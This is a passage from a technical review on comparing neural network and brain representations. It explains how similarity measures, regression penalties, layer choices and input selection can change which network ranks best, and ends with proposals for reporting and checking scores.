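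In simulations, nonlinear networks, including classifiers trained on real data, showed the same dip. Umar and Laio measured similarity by how well close neighbours in one network predict the order of distances in the other, so the result does not depend on CKA. They also found that either test error or similarity could improve while the other got worse, whereas Huh and colleagues expect competence and similarity to rise together as models grow.

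## Comparing networks with brains: when the choice of measure or fit changes the winner

Neuroscientists who compare networks with a brain usually want to know which of several candidate networks responds most like a given brain area. They often treat the winner as a clue to what the area does. If a network trained to recognize objects matches an area best, they may infer that the area serves object recognition too. They can therefore reach a different conclusion about the brain if a different network wins.

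### Two routes to a ranking

One route is to compute a similarity score such as CKA or RSA from the two systems' responses as they stand. The other is to predict the recordings from the network's activations. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (2025) draws a similar line between measures that compare tables of similarities between stimuli and measures that first align the units of the two systems. Linear regression is the most flexible of the common alignment methods. With network activations X and recordings Y, it finds the weights

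$$\hat W=\arg\min_W\ \lVert Y-XW\rVert_F^2+\kappa\lVert W\rVert_F^2,$$

and the score is the correlation between predicted and recorded responses to new inputs, or the share of variance explained. As in ridge CCA, the penalty κ multiplies each direction of X by λ/(λ + κ), where λ is its eigenvalue, but here only the network's directions are affected. Some researchers also reduce the network to a fixed number of principal components first.

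A small example shows how these choices can change which network matches a voxel better. Network A has a large direction (eigenvalue 100) unrelated to the voxel and a small one (eigenvalue 1) that matches the voxel perfectly. In network B, the large direction (100) has a correlation of 0.8 with the voxel, and the small one (1) is unrelated to it. The table ignores sampling error.

| Method | Network A | Network B |
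|---|---|---|
| Regression, variance explained, κ = 0 | 1 | 0.64 |
| Regression, variance explained, κ = 1 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Regression, variance explained, κ = 2 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| Regression, correlation, any κ | 1 | 0.8 |
| Regression on the first principal component, variance explained, κ = 0 | 0 | 0.64 |
| Linear CKA | 0.01 | 0.64 |

The order flips at κ ≈ 1.5 if the score is variance explained, but never if it is a correlation, because the penalty only shrinks the prediction here and correlation doesn't depend on scale. With several useful directions, the penalty would change the correlation too. Keeping one component removes the part of A that carries the voxel's signal. B also scores higher on CKA, because that signal makes up very little of A's activity.

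Choosing κ by cross-validation is easier to defend here than for similarity scores, because every network has to predict the same held-out recordings. But it gives each network its most favourable fit, which can make the networks harder to tell apart.

### The same recordings, different winners

Real data show the same kind of disagreement. *Beyond Object-Level Alignment* (Kamitani, 2026) compared fMRI recordings of five people looking at photographs with three image classifiers: AlexNet (an early convolutional network), ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16. Ridge regressions fitted on 1,200 images predicted brain responses from network responses, and the reverse, for 50 new images. The table gives identification accuracy, which is how often a predicted response matched the right image better than a wrong one (chance is 0.5). Each entry uses the best layer, and "higher visual cortex"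 combines areas that respond to objects, faces and places.

| Network | Network predicts V1 | Network predicts higher visual cortex | Brain predicts network (best area) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.75 |

AlexNet comes last when the networks predict the brain, but first when the prediction is reversed. It also has the three highest scores on both similarity measures, RSA (0.25 to 0.27) and CKA (all 0.46).

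Kamitani reports these accuracies to check the regressions, not to rank the networks, and there are reasons to be cautious about the rankings. When the regressions predict network activations from brain activity, each network is a different target, and AlexNet's activations may simply be easier to identify. The regressions used a fixed penalty of 100, which constrains networks with small activations more strongly unless one first standardizes the activations. Using only fifty images also inflates plug-in CKA considerably. But RSA leaves out the comparison of each image with itself, so this bias can't explain why RSA also favours AlexNet.

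In a 2024 study, revised in July 2026, Ansh Soni and colleagues found that different measures rank the same networks inconsistently. They conclude that the choice of measure strongly affects claims about which networks resemble the brain. Wu and colleagues cite the study as evidence that this choice can lead to qualitatively different conclusions about which systems are alike.

The disagreement extends to public benchmarks. Brain-Score ranks vision models by how well they account for neural and behavioural data. *How Aligned Are Different Alignment Metrics?* reports that Brain-Score's neural and behavioural scores correlate only weakly across models, and sometimes negatively.

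Studies even disagree on how a network's accuracy or complexity relates to its similarity to the brain. According to *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, networks that classify photographs more accurately tend to have higher Brain-Scores, though the trend levels off, while a study using RSA found that more complex networks matched human brain activity less well. The paper's own measure compares systems only along the directions relevant to a classification task, and the similarity it found between networks and monkey recordings fell as the networks' accuracy rose. These studies used different recordings and networks, so the choice of measure is only one possible reason for the conflict.

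### High scores without the task variable

In *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, Cloos and colleagues (2024) asked what a high similarity score guarantees. They used electrode recordings from five experiments on nonhuman primates, across various tasks and brain regions. They first compared two of these datasets with recurrent neural networks (which feed their activity back into themselves over time) that had been trained on tasks. Which networks were closer to the recordings depended on the similarity measure, as did whether the networks scored better or worse than two baselines made by altering the recordings.

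Next, Cloos and colleagues dropped the networks and optimized artificial data directly. They adjusted the entries of an artificial table of responses step by step to raise its score, so that one could examine what a high-scoring table contains. This works for measures such as linear regression, CKA and Procrustes similarity because one can calculate how the score changes with each entry. As *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence* summarizes the result, scores from both linear regression and CKA can be high even when the data do not encode the variables that matter for the task.

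Suppose, for example, that a recording has three components with 80%, 10% and 10% of the variance, and the animal's decision affects only the last. An artificial dataset that reproduces only the first component contains no information about the decision. Its linear CKA with the recording is still 0.98, and regression on it explains 80% of the recording's variance. The Procrustes cosine is 0.89, or 0.70 when converted to an angle and rescaled so that 90 degrees scores 0. So there is no general threshold for a good score, and Cloos and colleagues found that what counts as good also varies between datasets.

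The optimized data are artificial, so they don't show that trained networks reach high scores in this way. But Malhotra and Bowers (2024) raise a similar objection to Brain-Score in *Predicting brain activation does not license conclusions regarding DNN-brain alignment*. They ran a controlled experiment on which visual features drive Brain-Score's predictions of IT responses, and concluded that good predictions are a poor measure of alignment.

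### Can a method find the network that produced the data?

Nobody knows which network is truly closest to a brain, so researchers cannot use real recordings to check which ranking is right. In a model-recovery test, they instead generate data from one candidate network, which stands in for the brain. They then compare all the candidates with those data and count how often the network that generated them ranks first.

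In *Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, Avitan and Golan ran such a test with 20 vision networks and simulated human judgments. The task was the odd-one-out choice among three pictures that Takahashi and colleagues also used. Each network predicts the choice from the table of similarities

$$S=(XW)(XW)^\top,$$

where W is a matrix of adjustable weights. If a pair of pictures is much more similar than the other two pairs, the network will probably choose the third picture. With W equal to the identity matrix, the network is used as it is. With a full W, a layer of 1,000 units has a million adjustable weights.

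An earlier method used a penalty that shrank W towards zero, and a strong penalty could make predictions worse than with no fitting at all. Avitan and Golan instead shrank W towards a multiple of the identity, so a strong penalty returns the original network's similarities.

They first fitted every network to about 4.5 million real judgments and added enough randomness to match human inconsistency, since people agree with the majority choice only 67.8% of the time. They then used one network to generate artificial judgments and fitted all 20 networks, including the generator, to these from scratch.

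Guessing would identify the generating network 5% of the time. The success rate was below 20% with a few thousand judgments for fitting, below 50% with 100,000, and still below 80% with 4.2 million. Reducing every network to 500 principal components did not help, so unequal numbers of weights were not the main cause. The errors were also systematic. One version of CLIP often won when another network had generated the data, and four of the 20 networks had an average rank worse than second on data they had generated themselves.

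Fitting moves every network towards the human judgments, which erases some of the differences between networks. The networks whose similarities changed most were the hardest to identify as the one that generated the data, as were those whose fitted representations had a high effective dimension. Less flexible fits identified the generating network more often but predicted human choices less well. On the real judgments, several networks with a full W came close to the limit set by human inconsistency, and none was significantly better than the rest.

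The same thing may happen with brain recordings. Storrs and colleagues (2021), in *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human Inferior Temporal Cortex Well*, found that fitting improved the networks' match with human IT by 124%, after which quite different networks performed about equally well. However, Avitan and Golan caution that their behavioural results do not show how severe the problem is for neural data.

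Regression can do better than a fixed measure such as CKA. In the noise-free simulations by Yena Han and colleagues described earlier, CKA identified all of the generating networks and cross-validated regression identified most of them. But when the true network was missing from the candidates, regression was somewhat less likely than CKA to choose the wrong family. That second situation is closer to real research, because the brain is never one of the candidates.

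### Regression, RSA and pattern component modelling

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *No Universal Winner in Model Selection*, tested a wider range of methods on simulated data. Their candidate models were sets of 20 features, such as measured properties of words, rather than whole networks. The rival model was a copy of the true one with some features replaced. When the response was a weighted sum of features, regression chose the true model in 94.2% of simulations, compared with 91.6% for RSA with correlation distance and Pearson correlation. When the response depended on the distances between stimuli through an S-shaped curve, RSA chose the true model more often than regression (99.0% against 95.9%), but RSA with Euclidean distance did so in only 83.4% of simulations.

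They also simulated fMRI responses in 121 voxels and added pattern component modelling (PCM). This method calculates how probable the recorded patterns are if the covariance between stimuli has the form

$$\Sigma=\theta G+\sigma^2 I,$$

where G is the model's centered Gram matrix divided by the number of features, and θ and σ² are the fitted strengths of signal and noise. It therefore tests the model's geometry, as RSA does, but with an explicit account of the noise. The table gives the percentage of correct choices with 200 stimuli, strong noise and one of the ten relevant features replaced. Guessing would give 50%.

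| Method | Noise independent across voxels | Noise shared by nearby voxels |
|---|---|---|
| PCM | 94.7 | 98.4 |
| Regression | 92.3 | 86.5 |
| RSA, correlation distance | 91.4 | 88.2 |
| RSA, cross-validated Mahalanobis distance | 62.3 | 66.5 |
| RSA, squared Euclidean distance | 63.2 | 59.8 |

The choice of distance within RSA changed the accuracy by about 28 percentage points, while the choice between regression and RSA with correlation distance hardly mattered. A likely reason is that squared distances include the length of each response, so noise in one response affects all of that stimulus's distances. Double-centering would remove these terms and turn the method into linear CKA, but Gao and colleagues did not include that version. PCM led with shared noise, but it used an estimate of the noise covariance that regression did not have.

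Preprocessing could matter just as much. In real data on how quickly people recognize words, word frequency explained reaction times better than emotional content did by every method. With samples of only 50 words, RSA with correlation distance ranked frequency above emotional content in 72.8% of samples. Rotating the features onto their principal components, which discards no information, raised this to 99.0%. The rotation had no effect on regression or on RSA with Euclidean distance.

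Gao and colleagues also tested a common hybrid method, which uses ridge regression to predict the voxels from the features and then applies RSA to the predictions. Each voxel gets its own κ, chosen from values between 0.1 and 10 million. In weak noise, the hybrid raised the true model's score on new stimuli from 0.367 to 0.616, but the rival's rose from 0.333 to 0.585, so the gap shrank slightly. In strong noise shared by nearby voxels, the hybrid identified the right model 67.6% of the time, less often than plain RSA at 72.8%.

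These results support Avitan and Golan's conclusion that a better fit does not necessarily make the choice between models more reliable. Regression's good performance here may not carry over to whole networks, because a regression with 20 features and 200 stimuli is far less flexible than one with thousands of units.

### Orderings that survived a change of fit

Some results hardly depend on the regression settings. Kamitani's main analysis tests whether a brain and a network respond in corresponding ways to a change between images, for example from an object to an animal. A separate image model describes the change, and regressions predict the resulting change in each system. Another pair of regressions translates between brain and network. The score is 0 if translating the brain's predicted change gives the same result as predicting the network's change directly, and vice versa; shuffled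 data score 1. Of six image properties, whether the image shows an animal had the best (lowest) average score, 0.39.

Kamitani tested ridge penalties of 10, 100 and 1,000, each with 100, 500 and 2,000 selected inputs (voxels, when the regression goes from brain to network). For V1 and an early layer of AlexNet, the six properties kept the same order in all nine combinations. For higher visual cortex and a later layer of ResNet-50, the same property scored best in six of the nine. In this second comparison, with 500 inputs, lowering the penalty to 10 changed the best property by swapping the ranks of animals and texture.

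This is moderately reassuring, but the sweep covered only one participant and two pairs of brain area and layer. It also ranked image properties rather than networks. Within a pair, a given penalty acts on the same activations for every property. Networks differ in width and scale, so the same penalty can affect some more than others and change their ranking.

*Universal dimensions of visual representation* (2025) measured how well each dimension of a network matches other networks and how well it matches the brain. The pattern across dimensions was highly consistent whether the study used ridge regression, unpenalized regression or even one-to-one matching, which involves no reweighting. This study also compares dimensions rather than networks, so it does not test whether a ranking of networks would be equally stable.

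### Different questions or worse answers?

Two measures can disagree because they measure different properties. The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics* warns against confusing predictive accuracy with similarity, since a network may predict a brain well even if the brain predicts the network badly. In the earlier one-voxel example, regression correctly shows that A contains the whole signal, and CKA correctly shows that the signal is a tiny part of A.

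The choice of measure also matters for Kamitani's simulated brain, which encodes an object's position, size, orientation and colour. One network encodes only position, and another encodes only the other three properties. The first canonical correlation with the brain is 0.99 for both networks, because the brain also encodes everything that each of them does. Procrustes similarity, which also reflects what a network is missing, is 0.24 for the first network and 0.50 for the second. *Use case determines validity* argues that the purpose of a comparison determines which method is valid.

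This defence works less well for the recovery tests, where every method had the same task of finding the model that generated the data. Their success rates differed greatly, and the best method depended on how the data were generated and how noisy they were. The methods therefore disagree partly because they address different questions, but also because some are less reliable for a given question. Unrestricted linear fitting has a documented weakness in identifying mechanisms, though this matters little if the aim is only to predict recordings, for instance for a brain–computer interface.

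Another way to judge the measures is by how well they match the models' behaviour. In *Functional Correspondence*, Bo and colleagues compared 19 vision models using nine measures of representational similarity. They trained a linear classifier on each model's activations and checked whether pairs of models made similar decisions on 20 image datasets. Their ten behavioural measures included agreement on which images were classified correctly and on which categories were confused. Linear CKA and Procrustes distance followed these behavioural similarities most closely, while linear regression, the standard tool in neuroscience, did so only moderately. Soft matching, the optimal transport method, was best at separating convolutional networks from transformers.

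The behavioural measures agreed with one another better than the representational ones did, so they are a reasonable standard for judging the representational measures. But the decisions came from linear classifiers, which favoured CKA because, as Harvey and colleagues had shown, it reflects the average agreement of linear readouts. The study also compared networks only with each other. Murphy and colleagues found that, with brain recordings, plug-in CKA can rank the wrong layers as the best match for V1. The result supports preferring CKA to linear regression when behaviour is the concern, provided that the estimator is suitable.

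A researcher can also restrict the fit, which is an option between a fixed measure and an unrestricted fit. In *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, Thobani and colleagues (2025) base the permitted mapping on how one animal's responses relate to another's, and they argue that accurate prediction does not inherently conflict with identifying the mechanism. Avitan and Golan found a sharp trade-off between these two goals with linear fits, and they also suggest using differences between individuals to restrict the mapping.

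## Proposals for reporting and checking scores

Because the choice of measure or fit can change which network scores best, readers need to know exactly how a researcher computed a score. There appears to be no binding or widely adopted standard for reporting this. *ReSi*, a benchmark paper presented at ICLR in 2025, says that researchers often select measures without much justification and calls for shared best practices. Khaous and Wisniewski (October 2026) wrote in *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* that papers almost never report how researchers chose and grouped their inputs. The proposals so far include a naming scheme with a code repository, the ReSi benchmark, calibration against shuffled inputs, and a checklist.

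### One name, several formulas

Cloos, Yang and Cueva (2024), in *A Framework for Standardizing Similarity Measures in a Rapidly Evolving Field*, collected about 100 similarity measures from 14 code packages. For CKA alone, they needed 12 names to cover the versions in five repositories. These versions differ in the kernel, the HSIC estimator and the final transformation. Some packages return the cosine, while others return its arccosine, which is 0 for identical representations. Packages can also require different inputs, so their repository centers or transposes the data where needed.

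The paper shows the spread of scores only in plots, but networks A and D from the earlier example give an idea of how large the spread is. D is A with unit 1 shrunk to a quarter. The last column uses two unrelated random tables with 200 inputs and 8,192 units.

| Version of linear CKA | A and D | Random tables |
|---|---|---|
| Plug-in | 0.47 | 0.98 |
| Diagonal removed after centering | 0.16 | 0.17 |
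| Debiased | −0.04 | 0.00 |
| Arccosine of plug-in, in radians (0 = identical) | 1.08 | 0.22 |

A paper could call any of these "linear CKA". The second version comes from *Neural Networks as Paths through the Space of Representations*. Its bias shrinks as 1/n² instead of 1/n, but is still far from zero when layers are very wide.

Cloos and colleagues tested their naming scheme for similarity measures on 100 pairs of synthetic datasets, each with 40 inputs and 20 units. In each pair, one dataset was a noisy copy of the other. Implementations with the same full name gave identical scores. When the names left out the kernel, the estimator or the final transformation, some implementations with different scores shared a name. An arccosine applied to a score is easy to undo, but no formula converts a plug-in score into a debiased one, because the two depend on different features of the data.

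The test is a good way to catch mislabelled code, though it did not include layers with more units than inputs, where the estimators differ most. A measure's full name also leaves out the number of inputs, the layers and most of the preprocessing. Cloos and colleagues do not want their names for the measures to become a fixed standard, because new versions will keep appearing.

It is unclear how many researchers use the repository. Cloos and colleagues presented it as a workshop poster in December 2024. Its page on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, is named *similarity-repository* and lists version 0.0.1 with no description.

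### What ReSi tests

ReSi compares 24 measures on 14 network architectures and seven datasets of graphs, text and images. Nobody knows the true similarity of two trained networks, so each of its six tests substitutes something that similarity ought to track:

- differences in accuracy between networks trained from different random seeds;
- differences in their individual predictions;
- whether networks learned from correct or randomized labels;
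- whether they relied on an artificial shortcut in the training data;
- how much the training data had been altered to make the networks robust;
- the distance between layers of one network.

No measure was best overall. Averaged over the tests, CKA ranked first for language, eighth for vision and eleventh for graphs. Jaccard similarity, which is similar to mutual nearest neighbours but divides by the size of the union, did best for vision. *ReSi* therefore recommends choosing a measure to suit the task.

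The team ran each measure with one group of settings, mostly those its inventors recommended. SVCCA kept 99% of the variance, CKA used a linear kernel, GULP had a penalty of 0, and the neighbourhood measures used k = 10 with cosine similarity. The team left other values to future work.

A benchmark like ReSi can show that one configuration does better than another on a given test, but it cannot separate the effect of the measure from the effect of its setting. GULP is the clearest example. ReSi runs it with a penalty of 0, which gives every direction equal weight. For two full-rank layers of equal width p, GULP's squared distance is then 2p(1 − E), where E is the eigenspace overlap score, another of the 24 measures. In the detailed results for three networks, GULP and the overlap score are within 0.1 of each other in 16 of 18 entries. ReSi therefore mostly tests GULP as a measure of unweighted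 overlap, and its results provide no evidence about larger penalties, which Boix-Adserà and colleagues found to work best when networks differed in layer and seed.

The number of inputs also affects scores. The language dataset SST2 has 872 validation sentences, and BERT's last layer has 768 units. At these sizes, even unrelated layers have an average squared canonical correlation of about 0.88, so the poor results of CCA-type measures on this dataset may partly reflect the shortage of inputs. In the vision test of layer distance, the team flattened the matrices differently for measures that needed more inputs than units or were too slow, a solution it calls suboptimal. As a result, n and p were not the same for all measures.

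ReSi contains one small sensitivity test, since it includes two versions of Procrustes distance that differ only in whether the matrices are first scaled to unit norm. For graph networks, the distance's correlation with differences in predictions was 0.63 with scaling and −0.18 without. For BERT, scaling made the distance worse at separating networks by the labels they had learned from (0.49 with scaling and 0.86 without, where 1 is perfect separation). Replacing the scaled distance with an angle did not change the results, because the angle puts all pairs in the same order.

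The same design could test sensitivity properly if someone ran each measure over a range of settings and reported how much its rank changed. Choosing the best setting for each measure on the same tests would favour measures with many settings, so the choice would need separate datasets.

### Choices made before the measure

Khaous and Wisniewski argue that the choice of inputs can matter more than the choice of measure. They studied how well 27 representations of speech recover the layout of vowels. Phoneticians can locate each vowel from the two lowest resonances of the vocal tract, so the correct layout is known independently of the networks. The effect of interest was a gap of about 0.05 in RSA score between trained audio models and simple spectral features.

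When two analysts each pick five English vowel categories at random, their gaps differ by 0.146 on average, more than twice the effect in question. Varying the number of categories from 5 to 28 made no measurable difference to the average gap. This does not contradict the effect of n on plug-in CKA, because RSA leaves out self-comparisons. With few categories, however, the score becomes coarse. Five categories give ten distances, and their rank correlation can change only in steps of 0.012.

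The rule for discarding short recordings of a vowel also mattered. In Polish, the only language in which the spectral features did better, raising the minimum duration from 0 to 100 milliseconds narrowed the gap from −0.047 to −0.002. Khaous and Wisniewski had hoped to predict how much the rule distorts the result by comparing the mix of vowels in the kept and discarded recordings. The correlation across the 15 languages was only 0.12, so they recommend recomputing the result under several rules.

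Layer search accounted for 46% of the reported margin in speech. On dSprites, a set of simple images generated from known factors, it reversed a comparison:

| Representation | Best layer | Same relative depth |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.731 | 0.605 |
| CLIP | 0.649 | 0.466 |
| DINOv2 | 0.629 | 0.448 |
| Raw pixels | 0.693 | 0.693 |

ResNet-50 beats the raw pixels only when its best layer is used. Comparing networks at the same relative depth is not neutral either, since the relevant layer may be at a different depth in each network. But choosing the layer by leave-one-out also gave ResNet-50 a score of 0.605.

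These magnitudes come from data on vowels, and the result on categories comes only from English data. Every comparison needs a rule for which inputs to include, but grouping matters only if a row of the matrix averages several inputs.

### A checklist with one example

Khaous and Wisniewski's checklist has nine items, several of which they added after making the mistakes themselves. For instance, they had stored activations in single precision, which has about seven significant digits, and some distances were so small that their order depended on rounding. Recomputing the distances in double precision changed one score from 0.794 to 0.891, but scores at the reported layers changed by at most 0.007.

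*Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026), which compares networks with brain recordings and human judgments, is a good example of how to select layers and report uncertainty. It uses one set of stimuli to choose each network's layer and another to compute the reported score. Its confidence intervals come from resampling the second set 1,000 times while keeping participants and training seeds fixed, so they cover uncertainty from the choice of stimuli but not from the choice of participants or training runs.

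The table combines these proposals with others. Items marked "Inference" follow from how the measures behave, and this report cites no published recommendation for them. The last column fills in the checklist for an imaginary study of whether a wide or a narrow image classifier is more similar to a recorded brain area. The results in that column are invented.

| Item to report | Basis | Imaginary study |
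|---|---|---|
| Inputs and the rule for including them | Khaous and Wisniewski | 1,000 photographs from 50 listed categories; none excluded |
| Measure, estimator and final transformation | Cloos and colleagues | Linear CKA, debiased, corrected for missing units in the brain only; no arccosine |
| Versions and numerical precision | Khaous and Wisniewski for model versions and precision; inference for code version | Release number of the code; identifier of each trained model; double precision |
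| n, p and their ratio | Inference from the bias formulas | n = 500 for the final score; p = 200 neurons, 2,048 and 512 units; n/p = 2.5, 0.24 and 0.98 |
| Centering, scaling and flattening | Klabunde and colleagues on the kinds of preprocessing; inference for reporting each one | Each unit centered over inputs; no scaling; averaged over image positions |
| Every penalty, cut-off, σ, k or ε, and how it was chosen | Inference from the reversals they cause | None in the main score; ridge penalty κ in the sweep, relative to total variance |
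| Layers searched | Khaous and Wisniewski; *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* | 12 per network, chosen on 500 photographs and scored on the other 500 |
| Shuffled control | *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* | 1,000 shuffles; 95th percentile 0.005 |
| Uncertainty over inputs and units | Xiong and colleagues, for CKD; inference for CKA | Wide 0.42, narrow 0.36; 95% interval for the difference 0.01 to 0.11 |
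| Sweep showing where the conclusion changes | Khaous and Wisniewski for the inclusion rule; inference for other settings | Wide network ahead for relative κ from 0.01 to 1; order flips at 0.003 |

With this record, the laboratory can claim that the wide network is more similar to the brain area in its high-variance directions, but not in general, because the networks' order reverses when low-variance directions count more heavily.

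Readers can also use the record to check how much the choice of estimator affected the comparison. Suppose the participation ratio is 40 for the neurons, 60 for the wide layer and 20 for the narrow one. Plug-in CKA on shuffled inputs would average 0.10 for the wide network and 0.06 for the narrow one. That difference of 0.04 is two-thirds of the wide network's 0.06 lead.

In the preprocessing entry, "each unit centered over inputs" is clearer than "centered," which is too vague, or "centered rows," which can be ambiguous. ReSi's table lists "centered columns" for CKA and "centered rows" for GULP. ReSi puts inputs in rows, so "centered rows" would mean subtracting each input's mean across units. But the GULP entry also sets the norm of each row to √N, where N is the number of inputs, which makes more sense if the rows are units.

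Resampling inputs with replacement brings back almost all of the bias that a debiased estimator removes. Drawing 500 photographs this way produces many duplicates, and comparing two copies of a photograph amounts to comparing an input with itself. On average, there are nearly as many of these pairs as there are entries on the diagonal. For the random tables with 200 inputs and 8,192 units, the resampled scores would be near 0.98 instead of 0. The calculation should therefore skip pairs of duplicate inputs, and the unit correction should likewise skip pairs of duplicate neurons.

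A fixed threshold cannot replace the shuffled control. In *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026), researchers fitted linear maps between language models and accepted a correspondence if either the held-out variance explained or linear CKA exceeded 0.5. This rule accepted 12 of 20 null cases. A second test perturbed one model's activations, used the map to apply the corresponding change to the other model, and compared the effects on their outputs. It rejected every null case and accepted the genuine correspondence in all four configurations. To claim that two networks compute something in the same way, a researcher needs this kind of test in addition to a complete checklist.

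### Defaults, sweeps and computing time

Fixed defaults make papers easier to compare and leave less room for picking a convenient setting, but they can also entrench a poor choice. ReSi kept SVCCA's 99% cut-off in 2025, six years after Kornblith and colleagues had found that this setting was barely better than chance at matching layers of convolutional networks. The meaning of a default such as k = 10 also depends on the number of inputs, which is either 1,000 or 10,000 in ReSi's graph datasets. It seems best to report scores for both the common default and the setting that suits the question, and to state beforehand which of the two will decide the conclusion.

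Sweeps give a researcher more results to choose from, which makes it easier to report a false difference. If two networks are equally similar to a brain, and each of ten settings has an independent 5% chance of showing a false difference, the chance that at least one shows it is about 40%. Neighbouring settings give related results, so the real chance is lower, but still above 5%. Analysts also choose widely different methods when left to themselves. Khaous and Wisniewski cite a brain-imaging study in which 70 teams given the same data and the same nine hypotheses chose 70 different workflows.

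A sweep is more credible if the researcher fixes its range, its steps and the rule for a reversal before seeing any scores, and then publishes the whole curve. A dated public file is enough to prove that these choices came first. Khaous and Wisniewski registered ten predictions, five of which were wrong, and publishing that record makes their other results easier to trust. By their own account, two of the ten predictions left no record that an outsider can check, and they put their log of outcomes under version control only after computing the first six. Late in the work, they noticed that a group they had called self-supervised contained two supervised models. They kept the group as registered and reported how much this mattered.

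Computing time is a weaker objection to shuffling, at least for the common measures. A shuffle only relabels the inputs, so the program can compute each Gram matrix or neighbour list once and reuse it. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, the recommended 200 shuffles took 20 milliseconds per pair of layers for linear CKA and 52 for neighbour overlap on an older graphics card. At that speed, comparing every layer of an 80-layer model with every layer of a 24-layer model takes about 40 seconds for linear CKA and 100 seconds for neighbour overlap. CCA and Procrustes take longer because every shuffle requires a new matrix decomposition.

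Two hundred shuffles are enough for a stable threshold but too few for strict testing of many pairs, because the smallest p-value they can give is 1/201, or about 0.005. A simple Bonferroni correction for 204 model pairs requires a p-value of at most 0.05/204, or about 0.00025, which takes at least 4,079 shuffles. For linear CKA, that many shuffles still take less than half a second per pair of layers.

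Recomputing the activations can take far more computing time. Khaous and Wisniewski tested their minimum-duration rule on only eight of the 27 representations because their stored files for the others did not record how long each vowel lasted. Extracting those activations again would have taken about three days on a graphics processor. Saving an identifier and the basic properties of each input along with its activations takes almost no extra time or storage, and it allows later sweeps without recomputing the activations.
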